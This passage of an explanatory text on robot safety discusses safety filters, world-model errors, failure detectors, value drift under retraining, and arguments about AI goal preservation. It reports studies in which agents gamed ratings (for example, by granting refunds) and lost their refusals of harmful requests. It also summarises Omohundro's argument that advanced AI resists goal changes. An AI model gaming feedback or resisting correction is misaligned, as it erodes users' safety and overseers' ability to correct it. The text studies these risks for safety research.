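| Close the lid after pouring | The order of the actions | Whether the lid has sealed |
| Do not frighten the baby | Speed and noise near the cot | A slow, quiet approach that still frightens |
| Do not deceive | No physical limit | The rule itself |

Even physical rules can be difficult to enforce when a task is long and involves many contacts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, finds that filters are rigorous for low-level limits when engineers can model the robot's movements, but that formal methods offer little support for long tasks with many contacts. Risk can also build up over steps that each look harmless. The drinks robot might gently put a hot mug near the edge of a low table, where a toddler will find it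 ten minutes later, without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance.

Social rules have no physical quantity to limit. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) discusses instructions such as "do not escalate conflict". Someone has to turn such an instruction into a test that a program can apply during a conversation, but the right answer depends on the people involved and on facts that the program may not be able to observe. Ramnauth and colleagues use a second model to judge each proposed response and filter or redirect it. The judge is separate from the model that acts, as in a robot's safety filter, but it can misread the situation, so they don't claim a formal guarantee.

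Deception is harder still because it depends on the robot's reasons. If the robot tells the grandmother that her tea is on its way while the mug is still in the kitchen, it may have lost track of the mug, or it may have learned that this answer stops her from complaining. The robot says the same words in both cases, so a filter that ignores its reasons cannot tell a mistake from a lie. Ignoring those reasons also lets the filter keep working when the robot's policy changes.

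Designers can sometimes enforce a small part of such a rule physically, for example by wiring the camera's indicator light into its power supply so that the robot cannot film without the light coming on. But the robot could still give a false answer when the grandmother asks who has seen the recording.

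## Rules that depend on the robot's model of its surroundings

A safety filter needs a world model, even though it can ignore why the policy chose an action. The braking filter in the hall uses estimates of the robot's speed and its distance from the grandmother, along with a figure for its braking ability. If those numbers are wrong, the filter can fail to prevent a collision. A robot constitution has the same limit, since a model has to recognise a toddler before it can apply a rule about toddlers.

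A rule that depends on the robot's world model can fail in three ways. The robot may not perceive a person. It may perceive her correctly but mispredict the effects of its own action. Or its categories may change, so that a term in the rule, such as "person", no longer refers to the same things. Better cameras help with the first problem, but not when the robot misjudges how quickly it can brake or puts a clearly visible person in the wrong category.

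### People the robot has not detected

A filter cannot protect a child behind the armchair if the sensors have missed her. Designers can reduce this risk by making the filter treat any space the robot cannot see as if someone were standing there. The robot must then move slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see is clear. If it can brake at 2 m/s² and see only 10 cm past the armchair, its top speed there is $\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.63$ m/s. This rule slows the robot at every doorway, and it still depends on the child staying where she is and the sensors being right about which space is empty.

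### A wet floor

Now suppose the grandmother is in plain view, 0.4 m ahead of a robot moving at 1 m/s. Engineers measured the filter's braking figure of 2 m/s² on a dry floor. Someone has just mopped, and the floor now allows only 1 m/s². The camera may not reveal this, because an image leaves friction uncertain. By the braking rule from the previous section, the filter calculates a margin of

$$h = 0.4 - \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.15 \text{ m}$$

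but the robot really needs $1^2/(2 \times 1) = 0.5$ m to stop, which is 10 cm more than it has. Even if it brakes as hard as the floor allows from this moment, it hits her at

$$\sqrt{1^2 - 2 \times 1 \times 0.4} \approx 0.45 \text{ m/s}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filter immediately commands braking of 1.7 m/s², but the floor provides only enough grip for 1 m/s². The filter's calculated margin doesn't turn negative until the robot is 10 cm from her and still moving at 0.63 m/s, less than a fifth of a second before impact. The filter's code contains no error, and a better upstream policy would not have increased the grip.

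Designers could assume braking of only 1 m/s² everywhere, but the robot would then have to allow twice the stopping distance even on dry floors, and a waxed floor might be more slippery than the wet one. The robot could also compare its actual braking with what it commanded. After 0.1 seconds on the wet floor, its speed has fallen to 0.90 m/s instead of 0.83, so it can detect the error quickly. But by then it is 30 cm from the grandmother and needs 40 cm to stop, so it would have had to test its brakes before it came near her.

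### Several models at once

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the robot a set $M$ of candidate models instead of a single one. Designers prepare the candidates in advance. Each consists of equations for how things move, a control rule, and a computer-checked proof that the control rule keeps the robot safe if the equations are right. At each step, the robot may take only actions that every remaining candidate permits:

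$$A_{\text{allowed}}(s) = \{a : a \text{ is safe in situation } s \text{ under every } m \in M\}$$

It then compares the result with each candidate's prediction and discards any candidate that the observation contradicts.

Suppose the drinks robot starts with a dry-floor model and a wet-floor model. At 1 m/s it must keep 0.5 m clear, because that is its stopping distance under the wet-floor model. In an empty stretch of hall, it brakes fully for 0.2 seconds. The dry-floor model predicts that its speed will fall to 0.6 m/s, and the wet-floor model predicts 0.8 m/s. If the robot measures 0.6 m/s, it discards the wet-floor model, and from then on it needs only 0.25 m clear at 1 m/s.

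Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that favours informative actions of this kind, as long as they are safe under every remaining candidate model. They prove that the robot eventually rules out the wrong models if it always has a safe action that would show they are wrong.

Observation never contradicts an accurate model, so the robot never discards it, and the model's limits keep restricting the robot to actions that are safe under it. This proof of safety requires that an accurate model be among the candidates at the start and remain there, and that in every situation at least one action be safe under all the candidates.

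If the hall has been waxed and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs a metre to stop from 1 m/s, yet both of its models would allow that speed only 0.6 m from someone. A brake test would contradict both models and leave $M$ empty. With no model left to rule out any action, the published algorithm would permit every action. The theorem assumes this case does not occur, so designers would have to add an instruction to stop when no model fits.

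A puddle beside the armchair is harder to deal with. The robot tests its brakes on the dry part of the hall, correctly discards the wet-floor model, and reaches the puddle without it. Neither model was accurate for the whole trip, so the guarantee never applied. To handle changing conditions, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models whenever one part of a task ends and another begins. They tried this on a simulated car that had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian. The drinks robot could do the same at every doorway, but a spill in the middle of a room would not trigger the reset.

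The other main test was also a simulation, of a car that adjusts its speed to the car in front. An unknown factor, constant within each episode, multiplied the car's acceleration, much as the wet floor halves the robot's braking. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while an earlier method had 204. The candidates included the true factor, so the result supports the theorem but doesn't test what happens when the true model is missing.

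### Simulating each action first

A robot can also use a world model to compare how its possible actions, including doing nothing, would affect other people. Asimov's First Law requires such a comparison, and Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tried it on physical robots in *Towards an ethical robot*. Their "consequence engine" simulates each of the robot's possible next actions before the robot chooses one.

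The researchers used an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second e-puck played the part of a person. It drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect, and turned away from anything close in front of it. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions by the first robot, each 10 seconds ahead, and scored the danger to both robots. In their example, a score of 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole.

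| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this case it moves ahead and to the right, risking a collision to prevent a fall. In every run of the experiment, the robot left its route, approached the "person" and made it turn away from the hole.

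The researchers then added a second "person" at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, reports that in 33 runs the robot rescued one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. In those 14 runs it had time to rescue one, but it started towards one and then turned towards the other.

The robot had predicted both dangers correctly. But the rule gave no way to choose between two people in equal danger, and the engine chose again every half second with no memory of its last choice. Each simulation also followed a single action for 10 seconds, although the robot could change its action after half a second. So the prediction that heading for one "person" would save that "person" was true only if the robot kept going. Most of the successful rescues came from small differences in timing and position that happened to favour one side. The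 researchers decided against adding a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones.

The perfect record with one "person" also depended on favourable conditions. The researchers told the robot where the hole was, and a motion-tracking system supplied both robots' positions. The engine assumed that the other robot would keep moving in a straight line, which was nearly true, and frequent updates corrected the errors. A grandmother, however, may stop, turn round or reach for the robot's arm. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four successful experiments with a later version on a humanoid, again with a robot in the person's place. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out that both versions rely on simplified assumptions about where people are going.

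A formal proof doesn't remove this dependence. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares so that a program could check every possible run. They proved that if the robot registers a particular person as in danger and registers a safe path to them, it never registers that person as having fallen. They could not prove that nobody falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The proof covers only the robot's own record of events, so it would also hold for a robot with a broken camera.

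### What a calibrated alarm guarantees

Designers can't list every way in which a world model might be wrong, so some add a *failure detector*. This is a program that scores how far the robot's work departs from normal and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers often use a statistical method called conformal prediction. They record $N$ successful runs, note the highest score in each, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and take as the threshold

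$$\lambda = s_{(k)}, \quad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is now the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 19 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the highest score of all. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of coming out on top and setting off the alarm.

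This guarantee limits the probability of an alarm when the run succeeds. People near the robot care more about the probability that the detector misses a failure, but the calculation used no failed runs. A detector that produced random scores would meet the same guarantee and catch about one failure in 20.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, show how much the two quantities can differ. They tested detectors on two tasks with a physical da Vinci research robot and two in simulation, using 80 successful runs and 320 failures. They set every threshold in the table from 19 successful runs per task, with the same 5 per cent target.

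| What the detector scored | Camera | False alarms (%) | Failures caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between the scene and the world model's prediction | Wrist | 2.5 | 95.6 |
| The same mismatch | Fixed | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| How unusual the current observation was | Wrist | 2.5 | 61.9 |
| Uncertainty of the world model's prediction | Fixed | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Moving from the wrist camera to the fixed one eliminated the few false alarms but halved the number of failures the best detector caught. When the simulated robot held a needle insecurely, for example, the detector caught 18 of 20 failures with the wrist camera and none with the fixed one. Even with the wrist camera, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, in which time a drinks robot at full speed would have travelled about a metre.

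Engineers can instead limit how often the robot misses a danger, but this requires examples of danger. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops any run that looks unsafe. The program then marks out a region around the states where the person stepped in, large enough to contain a chosen share of future unsafe states. The researchers aim to do this with few unsafe examples, such as 25, and used the method to make a physical quadcopter fly more cautiously.

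*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that a warning system can keep its miss rate below $\varepsilon$ with as few as $1/\varepsilon$ examples. A limit of 5 per cent would need about 20 examples of dangerous situations, and a limit of 0.1 per cent about 1,000. No single household will produce 1,000 near-scaldings, so most of the examples would have to come from a simulator, which may also model wet floors incorrectly.

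A detector that sounds its alarm constantly would meet a limit on misses but be useless. Buyers would need to know both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, measured under conditions like those in their home. A guarantee on either rate can stop holding when the conditions or the robot's policy changes, which is one reason to recheck a detector after an update.

### When the categories change

A better world model can also leave a rule without a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the general problem an *ontological crisis*. Designers define an agent's goal in terms of its *ontology*, the set of things and states in its model. If the agent adopts a better model with different terms, the goal may no longer be well defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the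 movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

His proposed remedy is to translate the new model's states into the old ones. If $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that new state $s$ corresponds to old state $s'$, the value of a new state is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

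A program searches for translations between the two models, in both directions, that let each be used in place of the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it in the original model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

De Blanc tried this on a software agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first modelled the corridor as four squares, then learned that it had five. The best of ten searches for a match between the two models matched the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, so the goal survived.

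The middle square matched less clearly, corresponding to the second and third of the old squares with a probability of about one half each. Suppose designers had banned the robot from the second square because the baby's cot stood there. After the translation, the ban would apply to the middle square with a probability of about one half. A goal can include intermediate values, but a safety filter has to either allow the robot onto the square or keep it off.

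The drinks robot could have the same problem without any change to its filter. Suppose retraining replaces its categories "person" and "furniture" with finer ones that the network has learned, including one for large, soft, motionless shapes. The robot now puts the grandmother, asleep under a blanket, in the same category as the sofa cushions. It tracks her position to the centimetre, but the filter doesn't keep it away from her because she is no longer labelled "person".

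De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, requires the sensors and motors to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models, so it could not translate the categories of a household robot's neural network.

Designers can avoid the translation by stating a rule in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this for goals, because a reading is only a proxy for what people care about and the agent may learn to manipulate it. It may be good enough for the no-collision rule, since a laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest object without a category for people. But the robot would then have to treat the grandmother like the armchair, and a filter that keeps it 30 cm from every object would also stop it from handing her the tea.

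## How repeated learning can wear away a rule

A robot can also stop following a rule even though it still detects people and categorises them correctly. Each update changes its policy, memory or code a little, and the changes can add up to value drift. New training can overwrite an old restraint, or a goal that fitted the training examples can generalise wrongly. Stored experience can outweigh instructions, and a habit that helps in one setting can spread to another where it does harm.

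### Measuring drift

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, give a measure of drift for software agents that works equally well for robots. The safety of a system $A$ is

$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; y \sim A(q)}\left[\psi(y, c_q)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a task from a set $Q$, $c_q$ is the constraint that applies to it, and $y$ is what the system does. The function $\psi$ is 1 if $y$ meets the constraint and 0 if it does not, so $J$ is the rate at which the system meets its constraints. $A_0$ is the system before any updates, and $A_K$ is the system after $K$ updates. The system has drifted if $J(A_K) < J(A_0)$ when both versions are measured on the same tasks and constraints.

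Suppose engineers test the drinks robot in 200 simulated household situations. The original version keeps clear of people in 196 of them (98 per cent), and the version after 50 updates does so in 182 (91 per cent). Engineers who compared each version only with the previous one would probably have missed this decline, because the average fall per update is less than a third of one situation. Even for a larger fall, from 98 to 97 per cent, they would need about 2,000 tests of each version before the difference reached twice its standard error. Engineers therefore need to keep the original version's results and compare every later version with them.

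The measure also excludes some failures that resemble drift. Sun and colleagues found that language models refused far fewer harmful requests when controlling a robot than when answering in text. Three of the models refused in 41 per cent of trials when setting the physical robot's joint angles. But the models had not drifted, because they received no update between the two tests and their training had never fully carried over to robot control.

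### New training overwrites an old restraint

Suppose the family wants the drinks robot to fold laundry too. The manufacturer trains the robot's policy on thousands of folding demonstrations recorded in a utility room with no people in it, so nothing in the training preserves its habit of slowing down beside the armchair. Learning to fold changes the weights that produced that habit, and the robot now carries tea past the grandmother at full speed.

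Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured it on physical robot arms controlled by the model π0.5. When trained separately for each of five tasks, the model averaged 86.9 points out of 100. When one copy learned the five tasks in turn, it averaged 31.4 at the end, with 85 on the last task and 0 on the second.

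*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from simulations. Zhu and colleagues object that simulated tasks tend to resemble one another and may overlap with a model's original training data, so the model may seem to remember more than it would in a real workplace.

These scores measure skills, not obedience to rules. A family will quickly notice if its robot forgets how to fold laundry, but may not notice that it has lost a restraint until someone is in the way. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied restraints directly, using simulated robots, in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. One of the robots is an arm that must do everyday jobs without tipping over a coffee mug, and its job changes every two million steps. Existing methods generally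 failed to respect the safety limits and remember earlier tasks at the same time.

Software agents can lose restraints even when they produce their own training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested language models from two systems in which a model generates its own tasks and learns by attempting them. All the models became less safe on tests that included harmful requests, although their training data need not have contained anything explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in two models that the researchers tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training. Another agent, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions before its self-training and carried them out afterwards.

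### A learned goal generalises wrongly

A robot can also break a rule because it never learned it. In the drinks robot's training, the person who ordered a drink was always the one holding out a hand, so "give the mug to the person who asked" and "give the mug to the outstretched hand" led to the same actions. The policy learned the second rule. When a toddler at home reaches for someone else's tea, the robot hands it over. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and researchers had demonstrated it in simulated agents before 2025.

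In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on robot policies. They built pairs of tasks that require the same movements but differ in whether the result is dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a hob. They trained four vision-language-action models only on demonstrations of the safe tasks. In simulation, as each model became better at the safe tasks, it also completed more of the dangerous ones.

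The same happened on a physical Franka arm. After safe-only training, it completed 46.0 per cent of safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of dangerous ones. In the handover task, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby, the figures were 89 and 82 per cent.

These policies drifted during training by the measure $J$, but they had not become less restrained. The early versions seldom did harm because they were too clumsy to finish anything. Engineers therefore need to know whether a robot can perform the safe version of a task before they treat its failure to perform the dangerous version as restraint. They should also count near misses, because in simulation one model completed 33 per cent of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before harm in 61 per cent.

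### Stored experience outweighs instructions

A robot's behaviour can drift without any change to its weights. Suppose the drinks robot's constitution requires it to ask before clearing away a cup, but its planner also reads notes on past jobs. Each of twenty notes records a time when the robot cleared a cup without asking and got a thumbs-up. The planner may give those notes more weight than the rule and take away the grandmother's half-full tea.

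Shao and colleagues observed this in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model. The agent worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for requests for harmful code was 99.4 per cent without those notes in its prompt and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

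They also gave seven leading models invented histories of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the ratings that each action had earned. The models never acted against the interests of the user or the business without these histories, but did so in 71.8 per cent of cases on average when given them. One agent, whose past cases favoured reassurance, recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

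This drift can be abrupt. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until about the sixtieth. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. A household robot that learns from feedback could similarly pass a safety test and then fail it a month later because of a single good rating.

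### A useful habit spreads to the wrong setting

Suppose the drinks robot has to announce "hot drink" whenever it approaches someone. The father asks it to keep quiet while the baby naps. The robot rewrites its delivery routine to make the announcement only when someone requests it. This works well in the nursery, but the robot uses the same routine everywhere, so the grandmother, who sees poorly, no longer hears it coming.

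Shao and colleagues tested whether agents reuse their own tools safely. In each of 25 cases, they gave an agent a harmless job for which it might write a small program, then a similar job in which that program could be risky. Across eight models, the second job went wrong in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases. This rate has no earlier baseline, because the program did not exist before the first job. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and telephone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

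Changing the order of an agent's work can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let a program improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, judging the workflow only by how well it solved programming problems. The winning workflow wrote three answers and combined them into one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the success rate of those requests rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which is useful for an ordinary program but makes a harmful one more harmful.

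### Tracing failures to updates

Das and colleagues built SEABench to trace such failures to the updates that cause them. It contains 48 sequences and 480 tasks for a personal assistant that works with a fictional person's emails, calendar and health records. In the first half of each sequence, the agent may change its instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then switch off updating and give the agent tasks in which a new habit could do harm, though each task has a safe solution. A paired agent uses the same language model but never updates itself.

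The researchers ran the benchmark with three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

| Result on 720 safety tests | Agents that updated themselves | Paired agents without updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 340 (47.2%) | 257 (35.7%) |
| Safety failures | 316 (43.9%) | 0 |

Agents that could change their tools failed most often, in 55.8 per cent of tests. One took a tool that hid sensitive details by default and rewrote it to hide them only on request. The drinks robot did the same with its spoken warning.

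The zero in the table results from the method. The researchers were searching for failures, so a program rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the updated agent would fail and its pair would pass. The results show that drift can occur, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

A fairer comparison counts every version of a test that the program tried. Updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32 per cent, and the paired agents without updates failed 833, or 24 per cent. But the search also shaped these tests, so neither figure shows how often agents would fail in normal use. In 242 cases only the agent without updates failed, which suggests that updates sometimes prevented a failure, though chance could explain some of these cases. Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, including its own.

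### Few measurements on robots

*SEABench* and *Your Agent May Misevolve* study software agents, and comparable measurements on robots are scarce. Coursey and colleagues found only a few studies of whether robots and other controllers keep to safety limits as they learn new tasks. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark designed for humanoids that keep improving after delivery. To measure drift properly, researchers would have to test one physical robot against the same safety rules through a long series of updates.

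Some evidence concerns an earlier stage, when developers turn a vision-language model into a robot policy. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found that harmful intent in an instruction is harder to detect from a model's internal activity after robot training than before it. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) tracked a policy through 30,000 steps of training on movements in simulation. The policy's success on familiar tasks rose throughout, but its success on unfamiliar tasks followed a similar course to a measure of how well its internal representation of actions matched the meaning of the instructions. A manufacturer that tested only familiar tasks could therefore miss a weakening of this match that affects how the robot interprets a rule.

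### Keeping old lessons in the training

The best-supported remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into new training. With replay, Zhu and colleagues' model averaged 97.2 points after learning its five tasks in turn, more than with separate training. Storing only 2 per cent of the demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average. But the stored demonstrations also had to appear often enough in training, and the model forgot a great deal when they made up only 5 per cent of the training batches.

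To preserve a restraint, the store would have to include records of deliveries in which the drinks robot slowed down for someone. A fleet that keeps only recent successes could discard those records. Zhou and colleagues add that engineers should recheck old safety labels against the robot's present condition. An approach to the armchair that was safe with new brakes may be too fast with worn ones.

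Developers can also train a robot on examples of holding back. Chen and colleagues added one demonstration of stopping short of a dangerous task for every safe demonstration. On the physical arm, the share of dangerous tasks it completed fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs in which the safe and dangerous tasks looked very similar. The added examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, and the researchers did not train the robot on further tasks to see whether its restraint lasted.

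Another approach makes important weights harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the quantity that new training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how much weight $\theta_i$ mattered for earlier tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty protects the weights. If engineers estimate importance from completed deliveries alone, the penalty will protect the robot's ability to carry a mug but may not protect its habit of slowing down near people.

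*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) illustrates this problem with simulated walking and running robots that had a speed limit. A method that protected old weights but ignored the limit forgot much less than a method designed to respect it, though the researchers thought that ignoring safety would probably be unacceptable. A version that combined both aims also forgot less than the method designed only to respect the limit. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar combination that worked on a robot and kept safety violations under control on average in the conditions tested. A robot could still occasionally injure someone, for example by scalding them, while keeping that average low.

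### Repairing a system after it has drifted

Shao and colleagues tried to restore their agents' safety after the updates. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before the updates. For the other agents, they added a sentence or two to the prompt. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references and decide independently. In the prompt for the step that combined answers, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety.

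| What had changed | Measure | Before updates | After updates | With the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests refused (%) | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory of past cases and ratings | Unsafe decisions (%) | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Coding agent's workflow | Harmful requests refused (%) | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

Each prompt helped, but none restored more than about 30 per cent of what the agent had lost. A manufacturer would therefore do better to keep an earlier version and return to it than to rely on repairing the new one.

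Small modules make that easier. Developers increasingly leave a robot's main weights alone and put each new skill in a separate component, according to Nguyen and colleagues. One system they describe learned 18 skills this way with 16.0 per cent forgetting, compared with 20.8 per cent for the best competing method. Another reportedly showed no forgetting across ten tasks. These figures again measure how well robots retain skills, not rules. If the laundry module makes the drinks robot careless, engineers can remove it, but they must also find any notes and later modules that depended on it. Two modules that are each safe alone may also conflict, since a change in one part of a robot can affect the others.

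Monitoring can catch some of the remaining failures. Das and colleagues trained a monitor to look for unresolved risks in the written reasoning of agents based on Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8 per cent of those that came from changed tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a tool it uses. For example, the drinks robot's planner might write "deliver the tea" while its delivery routine omits the warning. Many robot policies produce movements without written reasoning to check.

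Gao and colleagues point out that an update can also undermine a safeguard that has not changed, for example by making a monitor's calibration outdated. They recommend testing each new policy together with its monitor, safety filter and backup, because better performance at a task is not evidence of safety.

### When a change is legitimate

A robot that never changed its behaviour would not drift, but it could not learn either. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a physical robot has to forget some things, such as the calibration of a part that a technician has replaced. If the drinks robot gets new brakes, it should discard the stopping distances it learned with the old ones. This changes how the robot follows the rule against hitting people but not the rule itself, so a good test would measure its clearance from people instead of checking whether it brakes at the old point.

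Sometimes a rule should change. Parents might ban their robot from the nursery while their baby is small, then lift the ban two years later. When the robot enters the room, its score on the original tests falls, even though it is doing what they asked. Engineers can handle this by recording who changed the rule and when, then scoring the robot's new version on both the old and the revised tests. Any fall on the old tests that the rule change does not explain is drift.

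Before any update, someone with the authority to change the rule should decide whether to change it. If engineers revise a test after the robot fails it, they can hide any drift. A system that resisted every change to its goals would also avoid drift, but people could not correct its mistakes.

The problem is harder when people's expectations change along with the robot. Suppose its route moves a little closer to the grandmother's chair with each update, and she gets used to each new distance. She didn't object to any single step, but nobody asked her about the total change. A robot that treats her silence as approval would count every delivery as a success. Her family could find out what she wants by showing her the original distance and the current one and asking which she prefers.

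## Robots that can change their own goals and learning procedures

All the drift described so far could happen without the robot predicting how an update would change its goals. A more capable robot might make that prediction and decide for itself whether to adopt the update. Whether it kept a designer's rule would then depend on how it judged the update and whether anything outside the robot could overrule its decision.

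### The argument for goal preservation

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification. The argument assumes that such a system chooses the actions that best serve its goal and can predict the effects of changing itself. If it adopted a new goal, it would pursue that goal from then on and probably neglect the old one. It judges the change only by its old goal, so it rejects the change.

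In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning them, so that it works against everything it used to value. He expects the same agent to welcome improvements to its algorithms, because a better way of serving its goal would help it for the rest of its existence.

He allows for a few odd exceptions. A system might have a goal about its own stored goal, which it can achieve only by changing what is stored. It might have a very large goal and delete the parts it never expects to use. In a conflict, it might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to an opponent as a deterrent.

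The argument applies to systems that plan and can model themselves. The drinks robot's policy copies successful deliveries and makes no predictions about its next version. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the robot to protect a goal, and its behavior can drift.

### One offer, three robots

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. They proved this for idealised agents and did not run experiments with robots.

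In their model, an agent can choose a new utility function at every step along with its ordinary action. A *utility function* $u$ gives each situation a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores of all future steps, multiplying by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so that later steps count for less. The three types of agent calculate this total differently:

$$V_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

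$$V_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, $u_{k+1}$, while the other two use their present one, $u_t$. The label "same" means the agent expects to keep following its present plan however it modifies itself, while "real" means it accounts for how a modification will change its later actions.

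A hypothetical cleaning robot scores 0.1 for every step on which the rooms are clean. Someone offers to rewrite the robot so that it scores 1 for every step on which it is idle. The rooms become dirty as soon as it stops working. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots$ add up to 10, so a robot that always cleans has a total score of $0.1 \times 10 = 1$.

| Type of robot | Expected total if it refuses | Expected total if it accepts | Decision |
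|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 | 10 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Realistic | 1 | 0 | Refuses |

The hedonistic robot accepts because it expects to score 1 on every step once idleness is its goal. If it could choose its own new goal, it might pick a utility function that gives every situation the top score. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal choice for such an agent. They warn that a system built to maximise its score at each step, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to make this change. But ordinary learning isn't self-modification in their model, because the learning procedure stays fixed even as the robot's behaviour changes.

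The ignorant robot expects to keep cleaning whether it accepts or not, so it rates both options equally. If it happens to accept, the rooms get dirty. It might also damage its own computer because it doesn't expect the damage to affect what it does next. Everitt and colleagues think designers will typically build this kind of agent if they assume its actions can affect only the outside world.

The realistic robot predicts that it would stop cleaning, and it scores the resulting dirty rooms 0 by its present standard. It would refuse even an offer of a million times its present score. But it would accept a faster cleaning routine that kept the rooms just as clean and left it time to clean another room.

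### When self-modification is harmless

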